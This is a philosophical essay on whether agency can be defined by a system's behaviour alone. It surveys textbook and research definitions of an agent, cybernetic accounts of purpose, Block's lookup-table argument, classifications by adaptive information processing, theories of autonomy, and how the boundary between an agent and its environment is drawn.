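# Can agency be defined by behaviour alone? Sensing, action and goal as undefined terms in definitions of an agent

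## Which words do definitions of an agent leave undefined?

An agent is, roughly, a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. People are the standard example, and most writers add the other animals. There is less agreement about other cases. Some biologists apply the word to single cells, economists apply it to firms, and computer scientists apply it to robots and programs. Agency is the property that makes a system an agent. Philosophers care about it because it distinguishes what someone does from what merely happens to them. Scientists who study behaviour care about it because they want to know which things to study. They disagree about whether a system's behaviour, meaning only its outputs in response to its inputs, is enough to determine whether it is an agent.

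A definition of an agent should let us decide, from the facts about any system, whether that system is an agent. Four cases show why this is hard. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room and turns a heater on or off. A bacterium swims towards sugar. The wind carries a gliding bird, which corrects its course with slight movements of its wings, so nearly all the force comes from outside the bird. In Parkinson's disease, a person's own muscles make their hand shake, but nobody would call the tremor something the person does.

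Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde open *Defining Agency* (2009) with the bird, the tremor and a small wheeled robot that only moves around an arena. They work in robotics and cognitive science, and they want a definition that keeps the word's scientific and everyday meaning but is precise enough to apply. These demands conflict, because a strict definition easily becomes too narrow or too broad, while the everyday meaning is too loose to settle the case of the bird.

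### The standard definitions

The table paraphrases several definitions of an agent and picks out the words each one leaves to the reader's intuition. Most of the definitions were collected by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). They include the one in the standard AI textbook (Russell and Norvig 1995, chapter *Intelligent Agents*) and three from research on robots and artificial life, by Maes (1994, *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*), Beer (1995) and Smithers (1995). The collection also contains definitions from Franklin and Graesser's survey *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) and from Christensen and Hooker (2000), as well as a phrase from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who also uses it in *Molecular Autonomous Agents*. The table adds a definition from another AI textbook (Poole and Mackworth 2010, section *Agents*).

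| Source | An agent is ... | Undefined words |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | anything one can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors | perceive, act, sensor, effector |
| Maes | a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment | try, goal |
| Beer | an embodied system that pursues goals by its own actions, in long-term interaction with its environment | pursue, goal, own action |
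| Smithers | a system that can start and keep up an interaction with its environment as part of its normal functioning | initiate, normal |
| Franklin and Graesser | a part of an environment that senses it and acts on it over time, for its own agenda, and so affects what it senses later | sense, act, own agenda |
| Kauffman | a physical system able to act on its own behalf | act, own behalf |
| Christensen and Hooker | an entity in goal-directed interaction with its environment, under norms | goal, norm |
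| Poole and Mackworth | something that acts in an environment | act |

Smithers seems to avoid the suspect terms, but uses "initiate" to mean much the same as "act". The definition needs the word to exclude things like a river, which also keeps up an interaction with its banks. "Normal" similarly brings in a norm. Maes explains at some length that a goal may be a state to reach, a reward to maximise, or an internal need to keep within bounds. But the explanation relies on what the agent "tries to achieve" or "attempts to maximize", and a reader who could already recognise trying in an unfamiliar system would hardly need it.

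Poole and Mackworth have the broadest definition. Their examples of agents include a person, a dog and a worm, but also the wind, gravity and a lamp. They distinguish purposive agents, which have preferences, from non-purposive ones, which together make up "nature". But they say that whether an agent is purposive is "a modeling assumption", so a dog may count as purposive for one application and not for another. In the book's opening chapter, under *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, they explain acting only as "it does something".

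The second edition of 2017, in the chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, and the third of 2023, under *Agents and Environments*, leave the definition unchanged but revise the examples. They drop wind and gravity, add a corporation and keep the lamp. Nothing in the definition accounts for the change. Presumably wind and gravity came to seem odd as examples of agents, and if so, they were removed because of that impression.

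Franklin and Graesser found the same problem in software. They point out that Russell and Norvig's definition depends heavily on what counts as sensing and acting. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then "every program is an agent", including a payroll program. They therefore also require that the system's output affect what it senses later and that the system keep running over time. A payroll program fails both conditions, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits for the next call. The thermostat and the bacterium still qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accept in order to have a definition at all.

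The requirement of feedback is progress, since one can check for it without first deciding whether the thing is an agent. The "own agenda" is less secure. They explain that it may consist of evolved drives or of goals "designed in by some other agent", but the second of these relies on the word they set out to define. They suspect that each definition of an agent grew out of the examples its author already had in mind, and they say this is certainly true of their own.

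### The complaint of 2009

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that most definitions of an agent use intuitive notions of sensing, perception, action and goal. In this sense, "many definitions are not complete: they rely on additional undefined terms". This is not a problem for a researcher who only wants to study how an accepted agent behaves, but it is for one who wants to establish whether something is an agent in the first place, because the answer depends on how those terms are understood. Barandiaran and colleagues add that understanding agency and understanding action are parallel tasks, and that a definition of either should not presuppose the other.

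The reason for the rule is that "agent" and "action" are defined in terms of each other. An agent is something that acts, and an action, as opposed to a mere movement, is something an agent does. In the case of the tremor, the shaking is an action if the person does it rather than merely undergoes it, and the person does it if the shaking is an action. Both statements are correct, but they don't help us decide whether the shaking is an action.

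John Sowa finds this circle and another in *Agents*, a page on the basic categories of knowledge representation. He starts from the definition of an agent as an animate entity that can do something on purpose. Sowa argues that all senses of "do" share the idea that some agent causes a process for some purpose, and that a purpose is an intention of some agent. Both "do" and "purpose" are therefore explained using the term they were meant to define.

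The complaint about undefined words applies only partly to Kauffman, who uses the phrase about acting on one's own behalf to state the problem. Kauffman (2002) writes in *What Is Your Question?* that physics has no "doings", only happenings, and that a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient is just a physical system. Kauffman then asks what a physical system must be in order to act. The tentative answer is that it must be able to reproduce itself and to perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, which means using a flow of energy to do work and then returning to its starting state, as an engine does. Neither condition mentions action or goals, and a chemist could check for both. But a mule is sterile and plainly acts on its own behalf, so a definition may exclude some agents even without relying on undefined words.

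### Vague, circular or empty

An undefined word can make a definition vague, circular or empty. A vague definition leaves some cases that nobody knows how to decide, because it doesn't say, for example, how complex a "complex, dynamic environment" must be. Vagueness is the mildest of the three faults. Franklin and Graesser remark that concepts for real things always have fuzzy edges, and "bald" and "tall" are useful words despite theirs. Circularity is worse, because a circular definition decides no case for a reader who does not already have the answer. An empty definition sets a condition that everything meets. "Takes in input and gives out output" is neither vague nor circular, but a stone that warms in the sun and radiates heat at night satisfies it.

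A definition of an agent that avoids circularity can easily become empty. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) write their definitions in Z, a formal language for specifying software. They avoid circularity by defining an action without mentioning agents, as a discrete event that changes the state of the environment. Everything then has actions, even a coffee cup, which can support things and contain liquid. An agent is an object with a goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about, and the goal may belong to somebody else. A cup that holds my coffee is therefore my agent, and so is an upturned cup that serves as a paperweight, but the same cup standing idle on a table is only an object. A waiter who sees a half-full cup in a café may take it for either, depending on whether the waiter thinks a customer still wants the tea.

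This leaves a regress, since the cup gets its goal from an agent and that agent may get its goal from another. Luck and d'Inverno stop the regress with "motivations", which are desires or preferences that generate goals from within. They count a system as an *autonomous* agent only if it has motivations. But their formal specification treats motivation as a basic type, a set whose members are not analysed further, so "motivation" is now the undefined term. To decide whether a bacterium is an autonomous agent, we must find out whether it has motivations, and the specification doesn't help with that.

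### Must every term have a definition?

Sowa would reply to this complaint that no theory can define all its words, and that circular definitions are inevitable for the most basic ones. Newton's F = ma appears to define force by mass and acceleration, but one could equally use it to define mass by force and acceleration. Such terms get their meaning from the whole pattern of laws in which they occur, which philosophers call implicit definition. Perhaps "agent", "action" and "purpose" are terms of this kind, and a set of axioms could fix the meanings of all three together.

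The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the example also supports the objection. Taken alone, F = ma excludes no motion, because however a body moves, one can call its mass times its acceleration the "force". People have long suspected that force is a dispensable notion; Physics Today's *Whence the Force of F = ma?* cites a chapter titled "The Abolition of Force" in Bertrand Russell's popular 1925 book on relativity. The equation becomes testable when combined with a separate way of finding the force. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and their distance, and clocks and rulers give the acceleration, so the two sides of the equation could fail to match.

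Axioms for agency would need the same two advantages. Some systems must violate them, and there must be a way to identify what at least one of the terms refers to, such as the actions, without already knowing which things are agents. Suppose the axioms are that every action has an agent, that every agent has a goal, and that every action serves a goal of its agent. A falling stone satisfies all three if we call the stone the agent, its fall the action, and getting lower the goal. The axioms relate the words to one another but don't determine which things in the world they apply to.

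To break the circle, Sowa proposes to find out which characteristics of living things enable them to act as agents, and then to generalise. He starts from Aristotle's series of functions: nutrition, perception, desire, locomotion, imagery and thought. For a robot, nutrition would be recharging its batteries. The programme is reasonable, though perception and desire are themselves among the terms that need explaining. Sowa also grants that a formal definition would need a complete set of axioms for all the top-level concepts. Those axioms do not yet exist, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that producing them would take generations of analysts.

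Russell and Norvig give a different reply, from engineering. They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and expressly not as a line between agents and everything else. In their example, a clock can be seen as just an object or as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing and always does the right thing. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* they say that one could also treat a pocket calculator as an agent, but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand it. Their designer begins by listing the percepts, actions, goals and environment, and outside observers set the standard of success. A designer who has just mounted a camera and two motors on a chassis doesn't need to settle what "sensor" and "effector" really mean.

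Current work on AI agents also leaves such words undefined. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of systems that run on language models, defines an agent by perception, state maintenance, reasoning, action and adaptation to feedback, organised around a task objective that comes from outside the agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a goal specification part of the definition. Its questions about goals, such as who may change one and when a system should abandon one, concern how to manage goals that somebody has already written down.

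The complaint has little force for designers, because they have the parts list. A biologist looking at a bacterium under the microscope has no such list, and must find out whether a molecule in the membrane is a sensor or just something that other things bump into. One could instead deny that there is any fact to find out. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Agent Theories*, start from an agent as something that "appears to be the subject of beliefs, desires", which is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls an intentional system. But denying that there is a fact to find is a substantive view about agency, and it needs its own defence.

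### Variables without labels

Barandiaran and colleagues also apply their criticism to themselves. They first reduce the existing definitions to three requirements: a system must be distinct from its environment, it must be a source of activity there, and that activity must be subject to a norm, so that it can succeed or fail. These requirements are already enough to judge cases. The bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. The person with the tremor is a distinct individual and the source of the movement, but the movement is not subject to a norm, so the tremor is not agency. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the source of the activity.

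This is still a list of features, and a list can always grow. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), early writers on AI agents variously added mobility, truthfulness, benevolence and rationality. Barandiaran and colleagues instead want a *generative* definition, one that describes the kind of organisation from which the features follow. Water, for example, can be described as a clear liquid that boils at 100 degrees, or as H₂O. The molecular description explains why the other features occur together and gives a reason to stop adding to the list.

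They also propose a test for the ideal definition. Given a natural system, or a mathematical model whose variables and parameters carry no information about what they stand for, someone using the definition should be able to separate the system from its environment, state the norms it has to satisfy, and determine whether it is operating as an agent. This should be almost automatic and require no further interpretation.

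A thermostat and the room it heats can be modelled with two variables, x and s. Let x change at the rate −a(x − c) + bs, where a, b and c are fixed positive numbers, and let s switch to 1 when x falls below 19 and to 0 when x rises above 21. Here x is the room temperature, c is the outdoor temperature, and s shows whether the heater is on (1) or off (0). Without these labels, Russell and Norvig's definition can't be applied, because nobody has said which variable is a percept. Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition holds in both directions, since each variable responds to the other and affects the other's later values. By that condition, the room is as good a candidate for the agent as the thermostat. Only the undefined term "own agenda" could decide between them.

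Concepts outside mathematics could also pass this test, because a concept does not need sharp boundaries to pass. A definition could give the answer "to some degree", provided that the person applying it had not already assumed the answer by calling one variable a sensor. Barandiaran and colleagues present the test as an ideal and concede that their own definition, which is based on how a system maintains itself, is not yet complete. The test is lenient in one respect, since whoever applies it is given every variable in the model, both internal and external. A record of behaviour contains fewer variables, and whoever compiled it has already decided which are inputs and which are outputs.

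## Why does watching what a system does not settle whether it is an agent?

The word "behaviour" has at least three meanings, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. Suppose that a torpedo hits a ship. A *record* of its behaviour lists the sounds that reached it and the turns it made on that run. Its *policy* is the complete rule for how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, including what it would have done if the ship had turned away. The third meaning is the policy together with the *internal dynamics* that produce it. Two torpedoes might have the same policy even though one compares the signals from two microphones and the other searches a long list of stored instructions. Observers only have records. They can learn more about the policy by running more trials, but no finite number of trials covers every input. To learn about the internal dynamics, they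 usually have to open the casing.

Records of behaviour are weak evidence even in everyday cases. The philosopher Ned Block points out that the same motions could be a throw or a dance to get ants off. Knowing the policy would probably help us tell which, since a dancer stops when the ants have gone. It is harder to say whether anything about agency remains open once we know the whole policy.

### Purpose as feedback

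*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic attempt to define purpose from external behaviour. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime effort to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Rosenblueth and colleagues call any change of an object relative to its surroundings "behaviour", and they deliberately ignore the object's internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a soaring bird's flight is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, so that the object corrects its course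 according to its remaining distance from the goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a clock, whose hands move in an orderly way towards no particular final condition, or a roulette wheel, which is designed to have no purpose. They also apply the idea of feedback to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When these patients try to carry a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing in ever wider arcs. They compare this to a machine that overshoots its target, receives a stronger correction, and overshoots further the other way.

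This definition applies to policies, although it seems applicable to records too. The 1943 paper mentions a machine that is set to strike a luminous object but can't sense light. If the object stays still, the machine may follow the same track as one that steers by the light. Saying that the error controls the movement means that a different error would have led to a different movement, which a single run can't show.

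The weak point in Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purposeful behaviour is the phrase "may be interpreted". They concede that the definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because we are aware of our own voluntary activity. When we decide to drink, we select the purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. However, we know this from our own experience of drinking, and nobody has the same access to a torpedo.

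Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, remarks that on this definition even a static object "behaves" if the things around it move. "Correlation" is also undefined, and in its ordinary sense it means only that two things are mutually related. A firework that burns out and drops into a pond supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to the pond. Taylor doubts that anyone can pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Requiring feedback excludes the firework, since no signal from the pond corrected its path. It also seems to exclude a person who feels along the wall for a light switch that isn't there, because a nonexistent switch sends no signals.

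In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper but had offered no alternative. Taylor then explained purpose in terms of desire and belief, using "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him. This explanation covers the missing switch, because a person can want and expect something that does not exist. But anyone who doubts that the torpedo is an agent will equally doubt that it has desires.

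The philosopher Hans Jonas, writing in the early 1950s, had a deeper objection. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's. Jonas saw no reason to think that replacing the pilot with a regulator that steers just as well would pass the purpose to the regulator, or to the torpedo as a whole. Feedback explains how a thing reaches an end, but not why reaching it should matter to the thing. An organism has needs because it goes on existing only by its own activity, whereas a torpedo, which is destroyed when it succeeds, has no comparable needs.

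Jonas's argument applies to complete policies, because the pilot and the regulator could behave identically in every possible chase. It depends on the premise that purpose requires need. Jonas's support for that premise is awkward for a science of agency, since he thought that we recognise needs in other living things because we are alive ourselves, and that an observer who knew only the physics would miss them. Some biologists and philosophers have since tried to describe need as a feature of physical organisation, which such an observer could look for.

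### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that two systems can have the same actual and potential behaviour even though one is intelligent and the other is not. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Psychologism rules out only some ways of producing the behaviour, so it does not require all intelligent beings to work as we do. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, and we then discovered that their minds had a quite different design, Block would still count them as intelligent.

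An example of such a mechanism is a conversation machine, which McDermott (2013) describes in detail in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Programmers collect possible one-hour conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line from it. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

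If the other party can make N different remarks at each turn, there are Nᵏ possible histories by turn k, and the table must hold a reply for each. Even if N is only 1,000, that means a thousand replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 10³⁰ for the tenth. At two minutes a turn, the hour ends with the thirtieth turn, which takes 10⁹⁰ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. McDermott lets the judge type any string of up to 500 characters. With 50 keys, that makes more than 10⁸⁴⁹ possible strings for the first turn alone.

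Like a conversation, a simple device can have a huge number of possible input histories. A device with one on-off sensor, read once a second, has 2³⁰⁰ of them after five minutes, which is again about 10⁹⁰. A table listing a simple thermostat's response to every history would be enormous, yet the thermostat produces all those responses with a two-position switch.

Even if no such table could exist, the example still counts against defining agency by behaviour. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, say that the example matters only if Turing meant to define thinking, since a definition has to be right in all possible worlds and a practical test only in ours. McDermott doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make, but the distinction seems useful for agency. If a robot copes for five minutes with inputs that nobody planned, we can be sure that it contains no complete table and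 that something more compact produces its responses. This is a good inference from behaviour to mechanism, but it doesn't help to define agency by behaviour, because the definition would still give the wrong answer about the table if one existed. Dowe and Hajek propose requiring a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. That would exclude the table, but the size of a program is a fact about its inside.

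McDermott rejects the toaster verdict itself. Programmers routinely use automatic rules to transform a program into a faster one that computes the same thing. If there were a computational model of a human mind, such rules could in principle turn it into a lookup table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that we should ascribe to the optimised version whatever mental states we would ascribe to the original model. This makes the table harder to dismiss. But suppose someone filled in an identical table by rolling dice and got the same entries by chance. If we would call only the first table intelligent, because of what it was made from, then policy still does not settle whether a system is intelligent. A defender of behaviour has to say that both tables are intelligent.

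Block's conclusion about intelligence also doesn't settle whether the machine is an agent. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which the machine seems to lack because it never works anything out. A bacterium doesn't work anything out either, yet many biologists call it an agent. The table shows that a policy does not determine the mechanism behind it, but we need a further reason to think that agency depends on the mechanism. Block's remark that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is its programmers' suggests one, since its goals may be theirs too. But this raises Jonas's question about whose purpose the torpedo serves, and the answer does not depend on lookup, because a torpedo guided by a feedback circuit also serves somebody else's purpose.

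### Performance, blocked capacities and adaptation

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) make three objections to judging agency by behaviour. The first is that doing so is circular, because if we infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes "the de facto marker of agency", and mimics count as agents. But a definition that counts anything with a certain policy as an agent isn't quite circular, since it doesn't use the word it defines, though it might be wrong. Calling some of those systems mimics assumes that real agency lies in the mechanism, which someone who defines agency by behaviour denies.

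A better objection is that a system can have a capacity that something blocks it from showing. The best player at a poker table may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency in a body that can't carry out the intended actions. The poker player is a problem only if we judge by a record of what happened, since the player's policy, meaning what they would do in each situation, is superior whatever the cards. The paralysed person is a harder case. The whole body may do nothing whatever one says to it, so even the complete policy contains no actions. We could treat the brain as the system and its nerve signals as the output, which would give a varied policy again, but then what counts as behaviour depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

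Block also tries to deal with paralysis by replacing dispositions with capacities. A disposition is roughly a set of conditionals of the form "if input i occurs, the system emits output o". For a capacity, the conditionals have the form "if the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, it emits o", where s includes suitable beliefs and desires and working output organs. A paralysed person has the capacity without the disposition. This change works, but it describes the person by internal states as well as by outputs in response to inputs.

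Kagan and colleagues also compare artificial agents that maximise a reward with others that follow a rule driving them to explore as many paths of action as they can. The explorers can score just as well, and Kagan and colleagues suggest that they have more agency because their actions come from internal drivers. But the explorers' behaviour is also much more varied, so the example is evidence only against judging agency by scores.

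As an alternative they propose three classes of system, according to how a system turns its input I into its output R, with ε for random error:

| Class | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t) | The output is the input multiplied by a gain α, which may drift but does not depend on the input |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A fixed transformation T reshapes the input and may draw on a memory of past inputs |
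| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | The transformation itself changes, by a rule G, in response to the system's own output |

They hold that only systems in Class III can be agents, but they do not claim that every Class III system is one. Their example of Class II is a memristor, a circuit element whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. For Class III, they simulate a memristor that also adjusts the strength and baseline of its own input, using slow averages of its past activity.

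To tell the classes apart, they drive each device with a regular wave and plot output against input. A device without memory produces straight lines, the plain memristor retraces the same loop, and the adaptive one traces a loop that gradually drifts. They also sweep the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and estimate the gain over successive four-second stretches. After an initial period, the plain memristor's gain stays flat while the adaptive device's gain rises.

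These tests use only inputs and outputs. An experimenter who chooses the inputs learns much more than one who only watches, but still learns only the system's policy, and a large enough lookup table would produce the same drifting loop. The three classes therefore don't separate systems by what produces their behaviour, even though the criticism of behaviour seemed to require that.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on labels. In a Class III system, the transformation T changes over time, but the rule G that changes it stays fixed. If we count T as part of the system's internal state, we have a Class II system with a larger memory. For example, the simulated device's two adaptive quantities follow equations with constants chosen in advance, as does the internal variable of the plain memristor. The adaptive quantities only change more slowly. A reader who had the equations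 without the labels could not tell which variables were the "state" and which were the "transformation".

How a thermostat is classified depends heavily on such choices. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. The thermostat they simulate for Class I switches at regular intervals whatever its input, so it could not regulate a room's temperature. A thermostat with separate thresholds for switching on and off has a memory, because between the two its output depends on which threshold the temperature crossed last. Automatic volume control in a recorder, which lowers the gain when its own output has been loud, fits both Class III equations. This is no objection to a necessary condition, but it means that the condition excludes less than one might expect.

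### Doing things and keeping oneself going

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, describe a similar disagreement in artificial life, the field that tries to build or simulate lifelike systems. They sort the field's definitions of "autonomy", or self-governance, into two groups. *Behavioural* autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, and a system can have it even if a designer fixed what the system is and what it is for. *Constitutive* autonomy belongs to systems whose own processes produce and maintain them as distinct things, as a cell's metabolism maintains the cell.

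Behavioural autonomy covers both animals and robots, but many systems meet its requirements trivially, and engineers have applied the word even to a remotely controlled Mars explorer. Constitutive autonomy is defined more precisely, but hardly anything except organisms has it. Froese and colleagues therefore propose treating the two notions as two dimensions of autonomy. They judge that the artificial agents of 2007 were behaviourally more autonomous than those of the early 1990s, but that most research had not addressed how a system's identity could arise from its own operation.

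Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) take a stricter position in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*. They argue that a system whose designer has fully specified its identity, and which cannot regenerate itself, only follows the laws in its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance". If agency requires autonomy in this sense, no policy is enough to make a system an agent. Knowing how the controller works may not settle the question either. A robot and an animal could in principle run the same control process, and we would still need to know separately that the animal's process helps to keep the animal in existence. But this argument assumes that agency requires this kind of autonomy, and distinguishing the two kinds of autonomy doesn't show that it does.

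Rohde and Stewart take a middle position in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy* (2008). They accept that every judgement about autonomy is some observer's judgement, so ascribing autonomy can't be strictly separated from recognising a fact. But they hold that some ascriptions are better than others. A first impression that a lifelike machine is autonomous is a mere ascription. It becomes a "fortified ascription" when the observer supports it with a serious hypothesis about the mechanism that produces the appearance, and tests that hypothesis scientifically.

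They illustrate this with an experiment on how people recognise one another by touch alone, which Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). Two blindfolded people in separate places each moved a cursor along a line whose ends were joined, and felt a tap on a finger whenever the cursor met something. It could meet the other person's cursor, a fixed object, or a lure that moved with the other person's cursor at a constant distance from it. The participants had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

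Participants couldn't tell the other person from the lure, even though about 66% of the clicks were on the person, 23% on the lure and 11% on the fixed object. The other person accounted for 52% of all taps and the lure for only 15%, so participants were at least as likely to click after a tap from the lure as after one from the person. They clicked on each other more often because they met more often. When two cursors met, both people felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. When someone touched the lure, only that person felt it, and the lure soon moved away.

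The lure and the other person's cursor made exactly the same movements, so no one could tell them apart from a record of their movements. They differed in policy, that is, in how they responded to contact. The percentages alone would suggest that people recognised each other, so the experiment supports Rohde and Stewart's point that understanding a mechanism can correct a first impression. The experiment does not show that two systems with the same policy could differ in agency.

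### The case for behaviour

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, defends the opposite view in *Goal-Directedness is Behavioral, Not Structural* (2020). On this view, goal-directedness, the property of following a goal, is a matter of what a system does. Internal structure matters because it shapes behaviour and can be evidence of how the system would behave in untested cases. People worry about goal-directed AI systems because of what such systems might do, and a lookup table with the same policy as a dangerous planner would be just as dangerous.

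The argument seems right if we only want to predict what a system will do, and Block's machine is no counterexample for that purpose. The argument is weaker for other uses of the concept, because someone who asks whether a tremor was the patient's own doing, or whether a robot has its own goals or only its owner's, may already know what will happen next. A behavioural definition must also account for proofs that every policy fits some goal.

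A theorem from 2025 offers further support for defining agency by behaviour. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can combine many steps, in sequence or as alternatives. If the agent's chance of success is within a fixed fraction of the best possible for every goal up to a certain length, one can work out the environment's transition probabilities approximately from the agent's policy alone. The estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals. There is no such guarantee for agents that are competent only at single-step goals.

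The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the agent must press it ten times. With its first move, the agent must bet on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times, and it succeeds if it is right. If k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so a perfectly competent agent bets on more than six. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it bets on at most seven. This switch shows that the probability of the door opening is close to 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action yields a model of the whole environment.

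The result is surprising because a model of the world sounds like the kind of inner structure that behaviour might conceal. Broad competence guarantees that the system contains the information in such a model, but not that it stores the information in any particular way. A lookup table with a competent choice for every goal and every history would yield the same probabilities in answer to the same questions, so the theorem is compatible with Block's claim that mechanism matters.

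The proof also assumes most of what a definition of an agent has to supply. It begins with a set of actions, a set of states that the agent observes, and a goal that the agent receives in a form it can use. Engineers have already specified all three for a trained AI system, but a biologist would have to establish them for a bacterium before offering it any bets.

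## What decides where an agent ends and its environment begins?

Listing a system's inputs and outputs requires first deciding what belongs to the system. The division between the system and its environment is called the system's *boundary*. It is easy to overlook because engineers usually settle it before anyone asks about behaviour. But even the thermostat that keeps a room at about 19 to 21 degrees has several reasonable boundaries.

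| What we count as the system | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and switch | room temperature | an on or off signal |
| Sensor, switch and heater | room temperature, electricity | heat released into the room |
| Sensor, switch, heater and room | outdoor temperature, electricity | heat lost through the walls |

All three rows describe the same equipment, but the behaviour differs. Suppose the heater burns out in winter. The sensor and switch behave as before, since the room is cold and the signal is "on". The system that includes the heater has stopped responding to cold. If the system also includes the room, the temperature that the thermostat regulates is not an input. While everything works, this largest system loses about twice as much heat when it is 0 degrees outside as at 10, because the loss is proportional to the difference between the outdoor temperature and an indoor temperature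 of about 20.

The boundary also determines what counts as behaviour and what counts as mechanism. The signal from the switch to the heater is an output in the first row and an internal event in the second. Block's conversation machine, which finds its replies in a huge table, is another example. The lookup is internal if the system is the whole machine, but if the system is only the part that searches the table, its requests to the table are outputs. So anyone who holds that behaviour settles whether something is an agent has to say at which boundary. Choosing every boundary would make the whole mechanism count as behaviour.

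### The observer who draws the line

Barandiaran and colleagues first require that a system be distinct from its environment, which they call *individuality*. In a uniform volume of gas, nothing marks off a system. Where there are distinct components, an observer can group them in any way, and the problem is to justify one grouping over the others. They give the example of a "workplace" made up of a table, a pen, paper, a computer and a lamp. The grouping is useful to us, but nothing holds these things together. Hooks hold the parts of a clock together, but what belongs to it *as a clock* still depends on our wanting to tell the time. They think people call robots agents only because the parts are fastened together and the whole does something a designer finds useful.

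They take from Jonas a contrast between the identity of artefacts and that of organisms. People give an artefact its identity, which therefore depends on their memory and traditions. If everyone forgot what clocks were for, there might be no fact about whether the winding key was part of the clock. An organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". On this view, bacteria were distinct individuals long before anyone existed to observe them.

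Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an account of agency has to explain how an agent defines itself as an individual. Otherwise the account needs an observer to separate the agent from its environment. That observer is also an agent, so a second observer has to separate the first from its environment, and so on without end.

The regress is vicious only if every agent's boundary exists because some observer drew it. Each boundary would then depend on an earlier one, and none would ever be established. Two observers could not solve this by drawing each other's boundaries, since each would have to exist before the other. But if we need observers only to *describe* boundaries, the regress is harmless, because an observer can describe an agent's boundary without anyone having described the observer's own.

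So the argument shows only that some observers must have boundaries that nobody drew, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that all agents do. One could accept that humans are individuals in their own right and still hold that a robot is an agent within the boundary humans gave it. Excluding the robot requires a further premise, for example that a thing whose identity comes from others can have only goals that come from others.

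A boundary can exist independently of any observer without being produced by the system itself. A raindrop has a surface whether or not anyone looks at it, but few people would call it an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define itself through its own activity, as a cell does by making its membrane. They add that it may still need other agents to develop and survive.

### A stick in the hand

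Even a person's boundary can seem to move. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which may count as part of what they act and observe with, depending on what they are doing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reports a point from the essay *What Is an Agent?* (2020) by Anna Harutyunyan, who works on reinforcement learning, that the boundary can plausibly be drawn with or without the stick. A person feeling their way through a dark room uses the stick much like a long finger, and the natural inputs are the knocks at its tip. If they run a thumb along the stick to find a crack, they are examining it as an object, and the inputs are the pressures on their skin.

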